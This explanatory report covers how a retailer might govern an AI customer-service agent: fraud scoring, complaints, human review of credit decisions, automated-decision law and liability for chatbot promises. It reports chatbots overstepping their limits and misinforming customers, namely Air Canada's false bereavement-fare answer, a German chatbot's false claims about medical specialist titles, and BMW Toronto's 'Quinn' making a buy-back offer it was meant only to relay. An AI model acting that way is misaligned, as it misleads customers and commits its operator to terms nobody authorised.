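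The agent should therefore use the score only to decide which claims to send to a person. Reviewing 43 flagged claims a day takes about three hours, and some will already be in the queue for another reason. The reviewer should see the facts behind the score, such as two earlier reports of missing parcels from the same address, because a bare "87% risk" gives her nothing to check. The courier may be at fault for those two parcels, since an honest customer in a large block of flats can easily lose several a year. Any accusation of fraud should come from a person who is prepared to defend it, not from the agent.

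A fraud model's mistakes can also end up in the training data for its next version. If the retailer records every refused claim as fraudulent, the data will include honest customers as examples of fraud. The training data should include only cases in which someone established what happened.

The 3% in this example is invented. Many published estimates of refund fraud come from companies that sell fraud detection or returns software, and their definitions often differ. The retailer would get a better estimate for its own customers by picking 300 of their claims at random and investigating them all properly, including those that look innocent. That estimate would still be imprecise. If nine claims were fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.5%.

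### When a message becomes a complaint

A claim can also be a complaint, even if the customer doesn't use the word. "My freezer has stopped working" is just a claim, but "I've been asking for three weeks and I've thrown away £80 of food" is both.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets complaints rules for regulated financial services in the UK, which could cover the retailer's instalment credit but not an ordinary dispute about a kettle. Under these rules, a complaint is roughly any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction with the service, justified or not, from someone who claims they have suffered or may suffer financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A remark to a chatbot can meet this definition. If the agent answers such a remark with "I'm sorry to hear that" and moves on, the retailer has failed to record a complaint.

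The firm then has to investigate competently, diligently and impartially, decide whether to uphold the complaint, and offer redress where appropriate. It normally has eight weeks to send a final response in which it accepts the complaint or rejects it with reasons. It also has to tell the customer in that response that she can take the matter to the Financial Ombudsman Service, usually within six months. If the firm can't finish in time, it has to explain the delay and tell her that she can go to the ombudsman anyway. A simpler procedure applies to complaints the firm resolves by the end of the third business day after it receives them. But a complaint counts as resolved only when the customer has indicated that she accepts the response, so the agent can't treat her silence as agreement.

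An agent can do much of this work. Using one procedure for credit and appliance complaints would be simplest for the retailer, because a customer who stops paying her instalments when her freezer breaks is likely to complain about both the credit and the freezer.

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log and acknowledge a complaint | Agent | A false alarm costs only a few minutes |
| Decide that a message isn't a complaint after all | Person | An unlogged complaint may never get an answer |
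| Collect orders, photos, repair records and full conversations | Agent | The complaint handler can check them against the originals |
| Draft a reply | Agent | The handler can change it or start again |
| Pay a refund the customer is owed, within the limit | Agent | She gets what she asked for |
| Reject a complaint, wholly or in part | Person | The customer bears the cost of a mistake |
| Approve the final response | Person | It commits the retailer to a position and starts the ombudsman deadline |
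| Set compensation for distress | Person | The right amount depends on the individual |
| Delete or alter a complaint record | Nobody, through the agent | The customer may need it as evidence |

Compensation for a financial loss is easier to calculate than compensation for distress. If the freezer's owner has receipts for £80 of spoiled food, someone can check them and work out what the retailer should pay, but no document shows how much distress two failed repairs caused. A missed delivery may be a nuisance to one customer and dangerous to another who keeps medicine in the fridge, and people in vulnerable circumstances don't always say so. An agent with authority to offer £50 for distress would also tend to pay the customers who argue best.

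### Complaints about the system itself

Some customers will complain that the agent misread the installation date, ignored a photo or wouldn't let them speak to a person. The agent shouldn't decide these complaints, because if it misread the date when it handled the claim, it may well misread it again when it investigates. A second agent built on the same model would be little better, as Anthropic found with its shop's AI manager.

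The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using automated means alone to decide appeals against removed posts or suspended accounts. Qualified staff have to supervise these decisions. The rule doesn't cover a shop selling its own goods, but the reasoning applies equally well to refunds.

The handler should be someone who didn't approve the original refusal. They should read the whole conversation before reading any summary by the agent, because the summary might leave out the message the agent misunderstood.

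One justified complaint about the agent may also mean that many more customers have the same problem. Suppose six people complain that the agent counted their 30 days from delivery instead of installation, and the retailer's records show that it did this to 90 customers. The other 84 may believe the answer they got was correct. The FCA expects firms to look for the root causes of complaints and to consider helping affected customers who haven't complained. The retailer should do the same for its appliance customers and contact all 90.

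### The right to reach a person

None of this helps a customer who can't get past the agent. The ACCC warns of "doom loops", in which customers describe the same problem repeatedly without reaching anyone who can solve it. In research that the ACCC commissioned, 45% of Australian consumers were concerned about being forced to talk to an AI when dealing with a business. Another survey, by Morning Consult for Zoom, found that 51% were dissatisfied with how well chatbots and voice bots resolved their problems. Zoom sells customer service software, so its figure deserves more caution. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call centre jobs after it introduced an AI chatbot, then reversed the cuts within weeks when calls increased.

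Some laws give consumers the right to ask for a person. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers request human intervention before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards, if the trader uses online tools such as chatbots. This would cover instalment credit that the retailer sold online to customers in the EU. Spain passed a broader customer service law in December 2025 that bars large companies from relying on automated systems alone and lets customers ask to speak to a person. The UK has no such general right for retail customers, but the CMA tells businesses that their agents must not make it difficult for people to exercise their rights.

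The retailer's list should prohibit the agent from refusing or delaying a customer's request to speak to a person. The agent may ask one question to find the right department, but it may not make the customer explain the problem again or try another automated fix first. If 60 customers a day ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes, the retailer needs six hours of staff time a day. Outside working hours, the agent can take a phone number and say when someone will call. The retailer should treat the date the customer first asked as the date of her claim, because otherwise she could miss a legal deadline while waiting for the call.

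## Credit decisions

A customer who gets a refund is better off, so the retailer can let its agent pay small claims and send refusals to a person. Credit is different because an approval can hurt the customer too. If the retailer lends her £500 for a fridge and she can't repay it, she may spend the next year short of money for food, and the debt can stay on her credit record for years after that.

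### Eight decisions in one row

The retailer's register has a single row for credit, which reserves both approving and declining for the credit officer. This is a safe start, but it leaves out most of what happens during the life of a loan. Suppose each borrower gets an account with a credit limit, like a store card, and repays each purchase in monthly instalments with interest. The retailer then makes at least eight kinds of decision, including whether to grant forbearance, which means letting a borrower in difficulty pay less or later.

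| Decision | What a mistake does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The borrower takes on debt she can't afford, and the retailer may lose the money | Free within a limit, after an affordability check |
| Decline | The applicant goes without, or borrows elsewhere at a higher price | Reserved |
| Set the amount | Too much is a wrong approval, and too little is a partial refusal | Free at the sum requested; reserved if lower |
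| Set the rate | The borrower overpays every month | Free at the published rate; prohibited otherwise |
| Raise a limit | Debt grows beyond what she can repay | Free within a limit if she asks and passes a new check; prohibited otherwise |
| Cut a limit | A purchase she was counting on fails | Reserved |
| Grant forbearance | A refusal can push her into default | Free for one short pause; reserved if refused |
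| Start collection | She faces added costs, distress and a damaged credit record | Reserved |

Offering £300 to someone who asked for £500 has to count as a refusal, or the system could avoid declining anyone by offering them £10. The row on rates is stricter than common practice. Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more, which lets them lend to some people they would otherwise turn away. But this means software sets a price for one person, which the retailer has already prohibited for fridges.

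In *Look before you leap*, Kisby, chief compliance officer at Lenvi, asks the FCA to set similar boundaries, with clear rules on when a person must review credit refusals, limit cuts and debt-related actions, especially if the customer may be vulnerable. Lenvi sells lending software, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the need for human reviewers.

### When an approval does harm

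A scoring model usually predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, but she may repay one she can't afford. Suppose she takes home £1,600 a month, spends £1,370 on rent, bills and food, and pays £150 towards other debts. That leaves £80, or £15 after a £65 instalment for a washing machine. She has never missed a payment, so the model rates her a good risk. She may well pay the retailer on time, but only by putting her electricity bill on a credit card.

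For regulated loans, the FCA requires lenders to consider both the risk that the customer won't repay and the risk that repaying will harm her. They have to ask whether she can repay without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering a significant effect on her finances. (A British shop's own interest-free credit is exempt if the customer repays it within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments, but she can be just as short of money.)

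The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) similarly requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest and to lend only if she is likely to meet her obligations as the agreement requires. Lenders must look at her income and spending and can't rely on her credit history alone. They may not use health data, other specially protected data or information from social networks. EU countries had to adopt national laws under the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

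The retailer has an unusually strong reason to approve too many loans. Let $p$ be the probability that a borrower defaults, $g$ what the business gains if she repays, and $\ell$ what it loses if she doesn't. Lending is profitable when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,\ell, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

Suppose a lender earns £40 in interest on a £500 loan if the borrower repays, and loses £300 on average if the borrower defaults. A lender that earns only interest would stop lending at a default risk of 40 ÷ 340, or about 12%. A retailer that lends the £500 to a customer buying a fridge also earns, say, £60 on the sale, whether or not the customer repays. Its gain rises to £100 and its loss falls to £240, so it could profitably lend at a default risk of up to 29%. These figures exclude the harm to the borrower.

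A wrong approval may also go unnoticed for months, because the customer is happy with her new washing machine and hasn't yet missed a payment. Once the mistake shows, the EU directive doesn't let the retailer cancel the loan, or change it to her disadvantage, on the grounds that it assessed her creditworthiness wrongly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

So the retailer should let the system approve a loan only if enough money is left over. With monthly income $I$, essential spending $E$, existing debt payments $D$ and the new instalment $r$, the condition is

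$$I - E - D - r \ge b,$$

where $b$ is a buffer for expenses like a broken boiler. If the buffer is £100, the applicant with £15 left goes to the credit officer, however good her score. The figures should come from payslips or bank transactions, because people who want a washing machine will soon learn what to type.

### What the law lets software decide

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement, if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. Even then, the customer must be able to give their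 side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid these rules by having an employee sign every refusal. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. It gave her a score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

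The court held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't owe a rejected applicant an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If banks regularly lent to people with low scores, the score might not count as a decision.

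The new credit directive applies more widely than Article 22. It gives consumers the right to human intervention whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and mention any automated assessment, the right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

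The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It will add requirements for these high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. The requirements were originally due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 in UK law with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British lender may now let software decline applicants if the lender tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain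 for decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records.

The UK safeguards probably apply to approvals too. For decisions by businesses, the act counts any legal effect as significant, whereas its rules for law enforcement count only adverse effects. An automatic approval that leads straight to a signed loan has a legal effect because the customer then owes money. On this reading, a borrower who realises a week later that she can't afford the instalments could ask for a person to review the decision.

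The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* still lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as having a similarly significant effect. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when a kind of decision matters greatly to some people and little to others, the draft encourages businesses to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart. The retailer can't know which applicants for a £200 loan need to replace a broken fridge and which want a second one, so it should give all of them the safeguards.

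In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't require a person to make the credit decision, but the lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it declines her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Similar duties apply if the lender refuses her a higher limit or offers a smaller loan that she doesn't accept. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations also require notice before certain automated lending decisions and, in some cases, a way to opt out, although they exempt data covered by federal financial privacy law.

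### Explaining a refusal

A lender that lets only a person refuse credit still has to explain each refusal. The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The contract was worth only €10 a month, so a retailer shouldn't assume that small sums fall outside the rules.

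The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but giving her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

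For the applicant with £15 left each month, the retailer could write: "We need you to have £100 a month left after your instalment. We would have approved this loan if your monthly income had been £85 higher or your debt payments £85 lower." She can check this against her bank statement and point out, for instance, that she paid off one of the debts in May. Some people will use such a letter to adjust their figures and apply again, which is another reason to verify income and spending.

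An explanation can satisfy the law and still not help the customer find a mistake. In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this with 8,860 UK adults from an online panel. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five invented credit card applications and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They earned money for every correct answer.

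The researchers built a simple model from the FCA's credit records to predict missed payments. Of the five applications, the model correctly approved one, correctly rejected one and wrongly rejected three. The first of these three was rejected because of incorrect data, which recorded a debt collection case that the applicant didn't have. The second was rejected entirely because of one real debt collection record, despite an income of £180,000. In the third, the model didn't take into account relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

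The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the model, including items it hadn't used, with their sources and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the data the model had used and how each item had affected the result. A third saw this with the sources and averages added, and a fourth also saw the exact rule. The last three columns of the table give the difference from the control group in percentage points.

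| Measure | All available data | Data used | Data used, with sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that the model ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

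People who learned more about the model's reasoning felt more confident and performed worse. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the model had followed it and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. This fits the large drop in performance among those who saw the rule. But the researchers call it a hypothesis, and they didn't design the experiment to test why people made mistakes.

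The participants also weren't real applicants. The researchers warn that their model is much simpler than a real lender's process and that the results may not carry over to other settings. Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Because all three errors were wrong refusals, it also didn't test whether people would notice if a lender approved a loan they couldn't afford.

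The letters that participants read, included in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), stated that the tool didn't make decisions on its own and that "the application would not be rejected by the tool alone". Yet only 46% of the control group correctly identified the description in which the algorithm flags risky applications for manual review, and the figure was 12 points lower among those who saw the rule. Many applicants may not understand that a person makes the decision, even if the letter says so.

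A lender in the EU can't just copy the control group's letter, because it doesn't explain how the model used the data. The retailer could list everything it held about the applicant and mark the items that affected the decision. None of the four groups saw that combination, so the retailer should test it before relying on it, for example by showing 200 people a letter with a planted mistake and counting how many find it.

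### "The system may approve but never decline"

Many businesses would let an AI system approve credit applications alone but require a person to make any refusal, since this gives most applicants an instant answer. The staff time this rule requires depends on how many applications the system can't approve.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 applications over 20 working days, or 50 a day. The model gives 700 of them a good score, but 80 of those fail the affordability check, so the system approves 620. The other 380 go to the credit officer. These are the 80 that failed the check, 70 with borderline scores and 230 that the system would decline if it were allowed to. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 95 hours.

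| Rule | Cases for a person | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every application | 1,000 | 250 |
| The system may approve but never decline | 380 | 95 |
| The system may also decline the 230, and one in ten of them asks for a review | 173 | 43 |

One officer reviewing applications for six hours a day can clear 24 cases. On average 19 arrive each day, so most people get an answer by the next working day. If a weekend sale brings in 200 extra applications and 76 of them need a review, an applicant at the back of the queue on Monday waits about three working days. The officer can clear only five more cases a day than usually arrive, so the backlog takes 15 working days to clear. The retailer should arrange extra reviewers before it advertises the sale.

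A long wait can have the same effect as a refusal. If a tenth of the 380 applicants give up and buy elsewhere, the retailer loses 38 people without declining any of them. It should count abandoned applications for the same reason it counts abandoned refund claims.

British law would allow the third rule in the table, which saves 52 hours a month, so the retailer needs a reason to pay for those hours. Suppose one in eight of the 230 proposed refusals, about 29, is wrong. If only a tenth of those applicants challenge the decision, a person reviews three cases and the other 26 applicants never get the credit they should have had. Under the stricter rule, the officer spends about two hours for each of those 26, provided he spots every mistake. At £30 an hour that is £60 each, which seems a reasonable price for preventing a wrongful refusal.

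The figure of one in ten is invented, but the FCA's experiment gives a reason to doubt that challenges would catch the rest. Among the participants who saw the exact rule, 69% accepted the refusal that failed to account for an income of £280,000, even though the letter included instructions for challenging it and they could earn money for getting it right. A real applicant may also be embarrassed, or assume that the computer has information she lacks.

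The rule's conditions for approving a loan need as much attention as those for declining one. Without the affordability check, the system would approve all 700 applicants with good scores and the officer would have 20 fewer hours of work, so a manager with a long queue will be tempted to drop the check. The rule also needs a cap on total daily lending. At £500 a loan, the system normally lends about £15,500 a day, and a fault that made it approve everyone would raise this to £25,000. A cap of £20,000 would stop it after 40 loans. The officer should also review about 20 approved applications a month, mixed in with his other cases, because he would otherwise never see any.

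### Has the officer decided anything?

Under this rule, the officer knows that, apart from those 20, the system has declined to approve each case in his queue. He could easily agree with the system every time.

Suppose he confirms 223 of the 230 proposed refusals, or 97%. He could be careless, but a careful officer would agree just as often with a system that was right 97% of the time, so the retailer needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. A second officer could decide 50 of the same cases from the documents, without seeing the score or the first decision. If that check suggests that one refusal in eight is a mistake, a careful officer would have approved about 29 of the 230. The first officer approved seven, so he is missing at least three-quarters of the mistakes.

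In that case, the retailer's decision is probably still solely automated, even though a person signs it. The SCHUFA judgment concerned an outside agency's score, and the court set no percentage for "almost all cases". But a lender that buys scores and confirms 97% of the refusals they indicate is plainly at risk. In Britain, anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), also a draft, reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

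Calling a decision "reserved" in the register doesn't change its legal status. If the officer merely follows the score, the retailer owes British applicants the safeguards for automated decisions, and in the EU it also needs one of the three exceptions. The simplest course is to offer every refused applicant an explanation and a fresh review.

The officer can add something only if he has information the model lacks and the authority to lend against the score. For example, an applicant's income may have dropped in the spring because she was on maternity leave, and she may now be back at work, but the model's data show only the drop. Kisby gives a similar example, in which a human underwriter might ask about unusual spending but a model would decline the application without asking.

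### The lenders' case, and bias on both sides

Reviewing every application by hand would make many applicants wait longer. In the example, 620 people get an answer within seconds. Manual reviews would take 250 hours a month, so the retailer would need at least two full-time officers to answer everyone. Someone whose freezer has just failed may prefer a quick decision from software to a slower, more careful one from a person.

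Lenders also argue that software is more consistent. Kisby writes that automated affordability assessments reduce variation between decisions and make them easier to repeat and audit. Two officers may well disagree about the same bank statement, and one officer may be stricter at some times of day than at others. But the argument comes from a software supplier, and Kisby gives no figures to support it.

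Automation could widen or narrow access to credit. A model that reads bank transactions might approve a careful young tenant whom an officer would reject for having no credit history. Kisby warns that automation may instead make things worse for people with thin credit files and deny them the chance to explain. The result depends on the data the model uses and what the business does with people the model can't score. If the business sends those people to an officer, the officer can at least ask them for other evidence, such as a record of rent payments.

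Bias can enter through the model or through the reviewer. As with discounts, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. German law partly addresses this by forbidding lenders to use a score calculated from address data alone. An officer who can overrule the model can correct its bias or add his own, and the retailer won't know which unless it checks both the model's output and the officer's decisions for bias.

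Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 500 from each of two groups. The system approves 325 people in the first group and 295 in the second, a gap of six percentage points. The officer then approves 70 of the 175 people left in the first group, but only 41 of the 205 left in the second. The final approval rates are 79% and 67%, so human review has doubled the gap, although different decisions by the officer could have closed it.

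The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or existing debt. The retailer should compare applicants with similar finances and have someone else reread the officer's refusals with names and addresses removed. The retailer may not know which group each applicant belongs to, and collecting ethnicity data brings legal duties. It can still give its officers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name, as it does when it tests the agent's discounts.

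## Promises and contract terms that bind the business

The retailer's staff and software can check a never list to see what the agent may not promise, but customers can't. Suppose the list bars the agent from changing a guarantee, and the agent tells a customer that a £500 washing machine comes with a free five-year guarantee, when the real one lasts a year. The customer sees the shop's name at the top of the chat window, and the false answer looks just like the correct one she got earlier about delivery times.

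The law determines whether the retailer has to keep the promise or pay for breaking it, even if the retailer considers the promise unauthorised.

### Four ways a promise can cost money

The first is an ordinary contract, which forms when one side accepts the other's offer. Courts mostly go by what the two sides said to each other, whatever they privately meant. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a case about automated trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explains that the test is what the other party had reason to believe. If the customer buys the machine because of the five-year guarantee, the guarantee could be part of the sale even though nobody at the retailer intended it. The retailer can withdraw the offer until she accepts it.

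Hinojosa also bases an argument on agency law. A legal agent is someone who acts for another. A business is bound by what its legal agent does within their actual authority, meaning what the business has allowed. It can also be bound by apparent authority, meaning what it leads customers to believe the agent may do. A shop may have to honour a 15% discount offered by a shop assistant even if the manager had told him never to go above 10%. She argues that the same should hold for chatbots, because they have the company's branding and an official customer service role.

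Lawyers doubt whether software can be a legal agent. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out that an AI system has no legal personality and can't enter into a contract itself. The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), likewise regards automated systems as tools with no will of their own, although it leaves agency law in place. This doubt may not help the retailer. If the software is only a tool, its promise is the retailer's own statement, like a price on a label, and the retailer can't argue that someone else exceeded their authority.

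The third route, negligent misrepresentation, doesn't require a promise. The customer has to show that the business carelessly told her something untrue, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. She may receive less than she would for a breach of contract. Say the washing machine needs a £180 repair in its third year. If the guarantee was part of the contract, the retailer owes her the £180. For a misrepresentation, a court might award the difference between the £500 she paid and what the machine was worth when she bought it. If it was worth £440 without the longer guarantee, she would get £60.

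Consumer law bans misleading commercial statements, and a business can break it before any customer has lost money. The law firm CMS reports a German ruling of 12 May 2026 about a chatbot that made false statements about medical specialist titles. The claimant wanted a court order to stop the statements, and the defendant argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The court held that the chatbot's answers were an impermissible commercial practice.

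### The bereavement fare

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements concerns Air Canada's discount for bereaved passengers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page of the website, which said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel.

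Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline says it also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

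In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected three defences. One was that the airline couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, though many retellings attribute it to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

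The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a website against another. For its third defence, the airline relied on its tariff, which sets out its contract terms with passengers. It never supplied the relevant part, so the tribunal held that it hadn't proved this defence.

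The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36, so the damages appear to be C$10 too low.)

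The decision has little authority as a precedent because the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind the courts. One member decided the case from written submissions, with Moffatt representing themselves and an employee representing the airline. In an email discussion among legal academics, one participant called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether the missing tariff had a clause limiting the contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would hold against a consumer. The tribunal couldn't consider either point. It also didn't find that the chatbot's answer was a contract, so the case only weakly supports the common claim that a business must honour whatever its chatbot offers.

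The ruling is still a useful warning. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and another tribunal could easily apply the same reasoning to a dispute over a washing machine.

### The car dealer's offer

A 2026 dispute over whether BMW Toronto was contractually bound by its chatbot's offer never reached a court. The Canadian broadcaster CBC first reported it, and Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* retells the story. Zack Giacomelli asked the dealer to buy back his 2021 BMW X3, which had developed serious problems. The chatbot, "Quinn from BMW Toronto", offered him C$27,162.79 by text message, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli asked for C$28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable, that "the team" would consider it, and that they should "lock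 in today at 3:30".

A sales representative then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and that the dealer would pay only C$20,000. The dealer agreed to honour the C$27,162.79 after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager said that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer, and that Quinn was meant only to pass on offers made by people. The dealer therefore had a rule much like an entry on a never list, but the customer didn't know about the rule or that Quinn was software.

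Lawyers disagree about whether the dealer had to pay. A Toronto litigation lawyer quoted by Jalopnik compares a bot to an employee whose mistakes are the company's responsibility. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from a dealers' association in Ontario, argues that there was no contract, because Giacomelli rejected the first offer by asking for more and the dealer withdrew it before he could accept. UCDA adds that Ontario law requires a signed written contract and requires people who sell cars to register, but has no provision for registering a chatbot.

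UCDA represents dealers, but its point about the counteroffer is ordinary contract law and would apply to a human salesperson too. The point depends on what happened, and press accounts differ. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports a counteroffer of C$28,000, while the Miami Herald reports that Giacomelli accepted the original offer. If he accepted it before the phone call, UCDA would have to rely on the rules about signatures and registration. A business that wants to prove what its agent offered, and when, needs to keep the whole conversation.

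### When the customer knows it is a mistake

Contract law also has a defence for a business that makes an offer by mistake to someone who knows about the mistake. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal describes two versions of this defence. Under common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Under equity, a second body of judge-made rules, a court in Singapore can set the contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and also behaved unconscionably, for example through sharp practice. English authorities tend to doubt that the second version exists, so a business in England can't count on it.

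Under common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract. If the retailer's agent types £30 instead of £300 for a fridge, a customer who spots the slip can't hold the retailer to £30. Suppose instead that the agent deliberately quotes £300 for a £450 fridge because the stock records wrongly describe it as last year's model. The customer knows it is the new one and stays quiet. The retailer meant to charge £300 and was mistaken only about its reason for choosing that price, so it is probably bound. In an English case that the Singapore court discusses, one company settled a claim for too little because its employee had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The settlement stood even though the other side had noticed the mistake and said nothing.

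The defence is most useful when an offer is absurd, but most wrong offers aren't absurd. If the agent wrongly takes £30 off each of 100 washing machines, the retailer loses £3,000, and no customer has reason to suspect a mistake. Giacomelli's offer was about C$7,000 too high, but someone who appeared to work for the dealer had given him a precise figure, and car owners often don't know what a dealer would pay.

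### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely rules out the argument that a business can't have agreed to something none of its employees knew about. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, reproduced in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they know, or have reason to know, will cause it to complete the deal. Other law determines the contract's terms.

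Under the act, a customer who types 10 fridges instead of one can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly once she notices it. A business whose own system makes an error has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the result is unexpected. Under an optional article, the customer can't rely on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet, because after several years of news stories about chatbots giving away discounts, a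 shop that lets a chatbot discuss prices might reasonably be expected to anticipate this.

*Quoine* dealt with the harder question of whose knowledge counts when programs make the contract. A company called B2C2 traded by algorithm on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. An error in the exchange's software led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law Network, and Quoine reversed them. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

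Neither side had known that the trades would take place, so the court looked at what the programmers knew, from when they wrote the program until the contract formed. The court's approach therefore covers a programmer who learned of the mistake after writing the program but left it running to profit. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The defence of mistake failed. The other traders had not expected such prices, but the majority treated this as a wrong assumption about how the platform worked, not a mistake about a term of the contract.

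The court's reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and nobody can infer its answers from what its programmer intended. UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind for automated systems but left it to judges. The issue seldom matters when a person chats with the retailer's agent, because she reads the offer herself and a court can ask what she knew.

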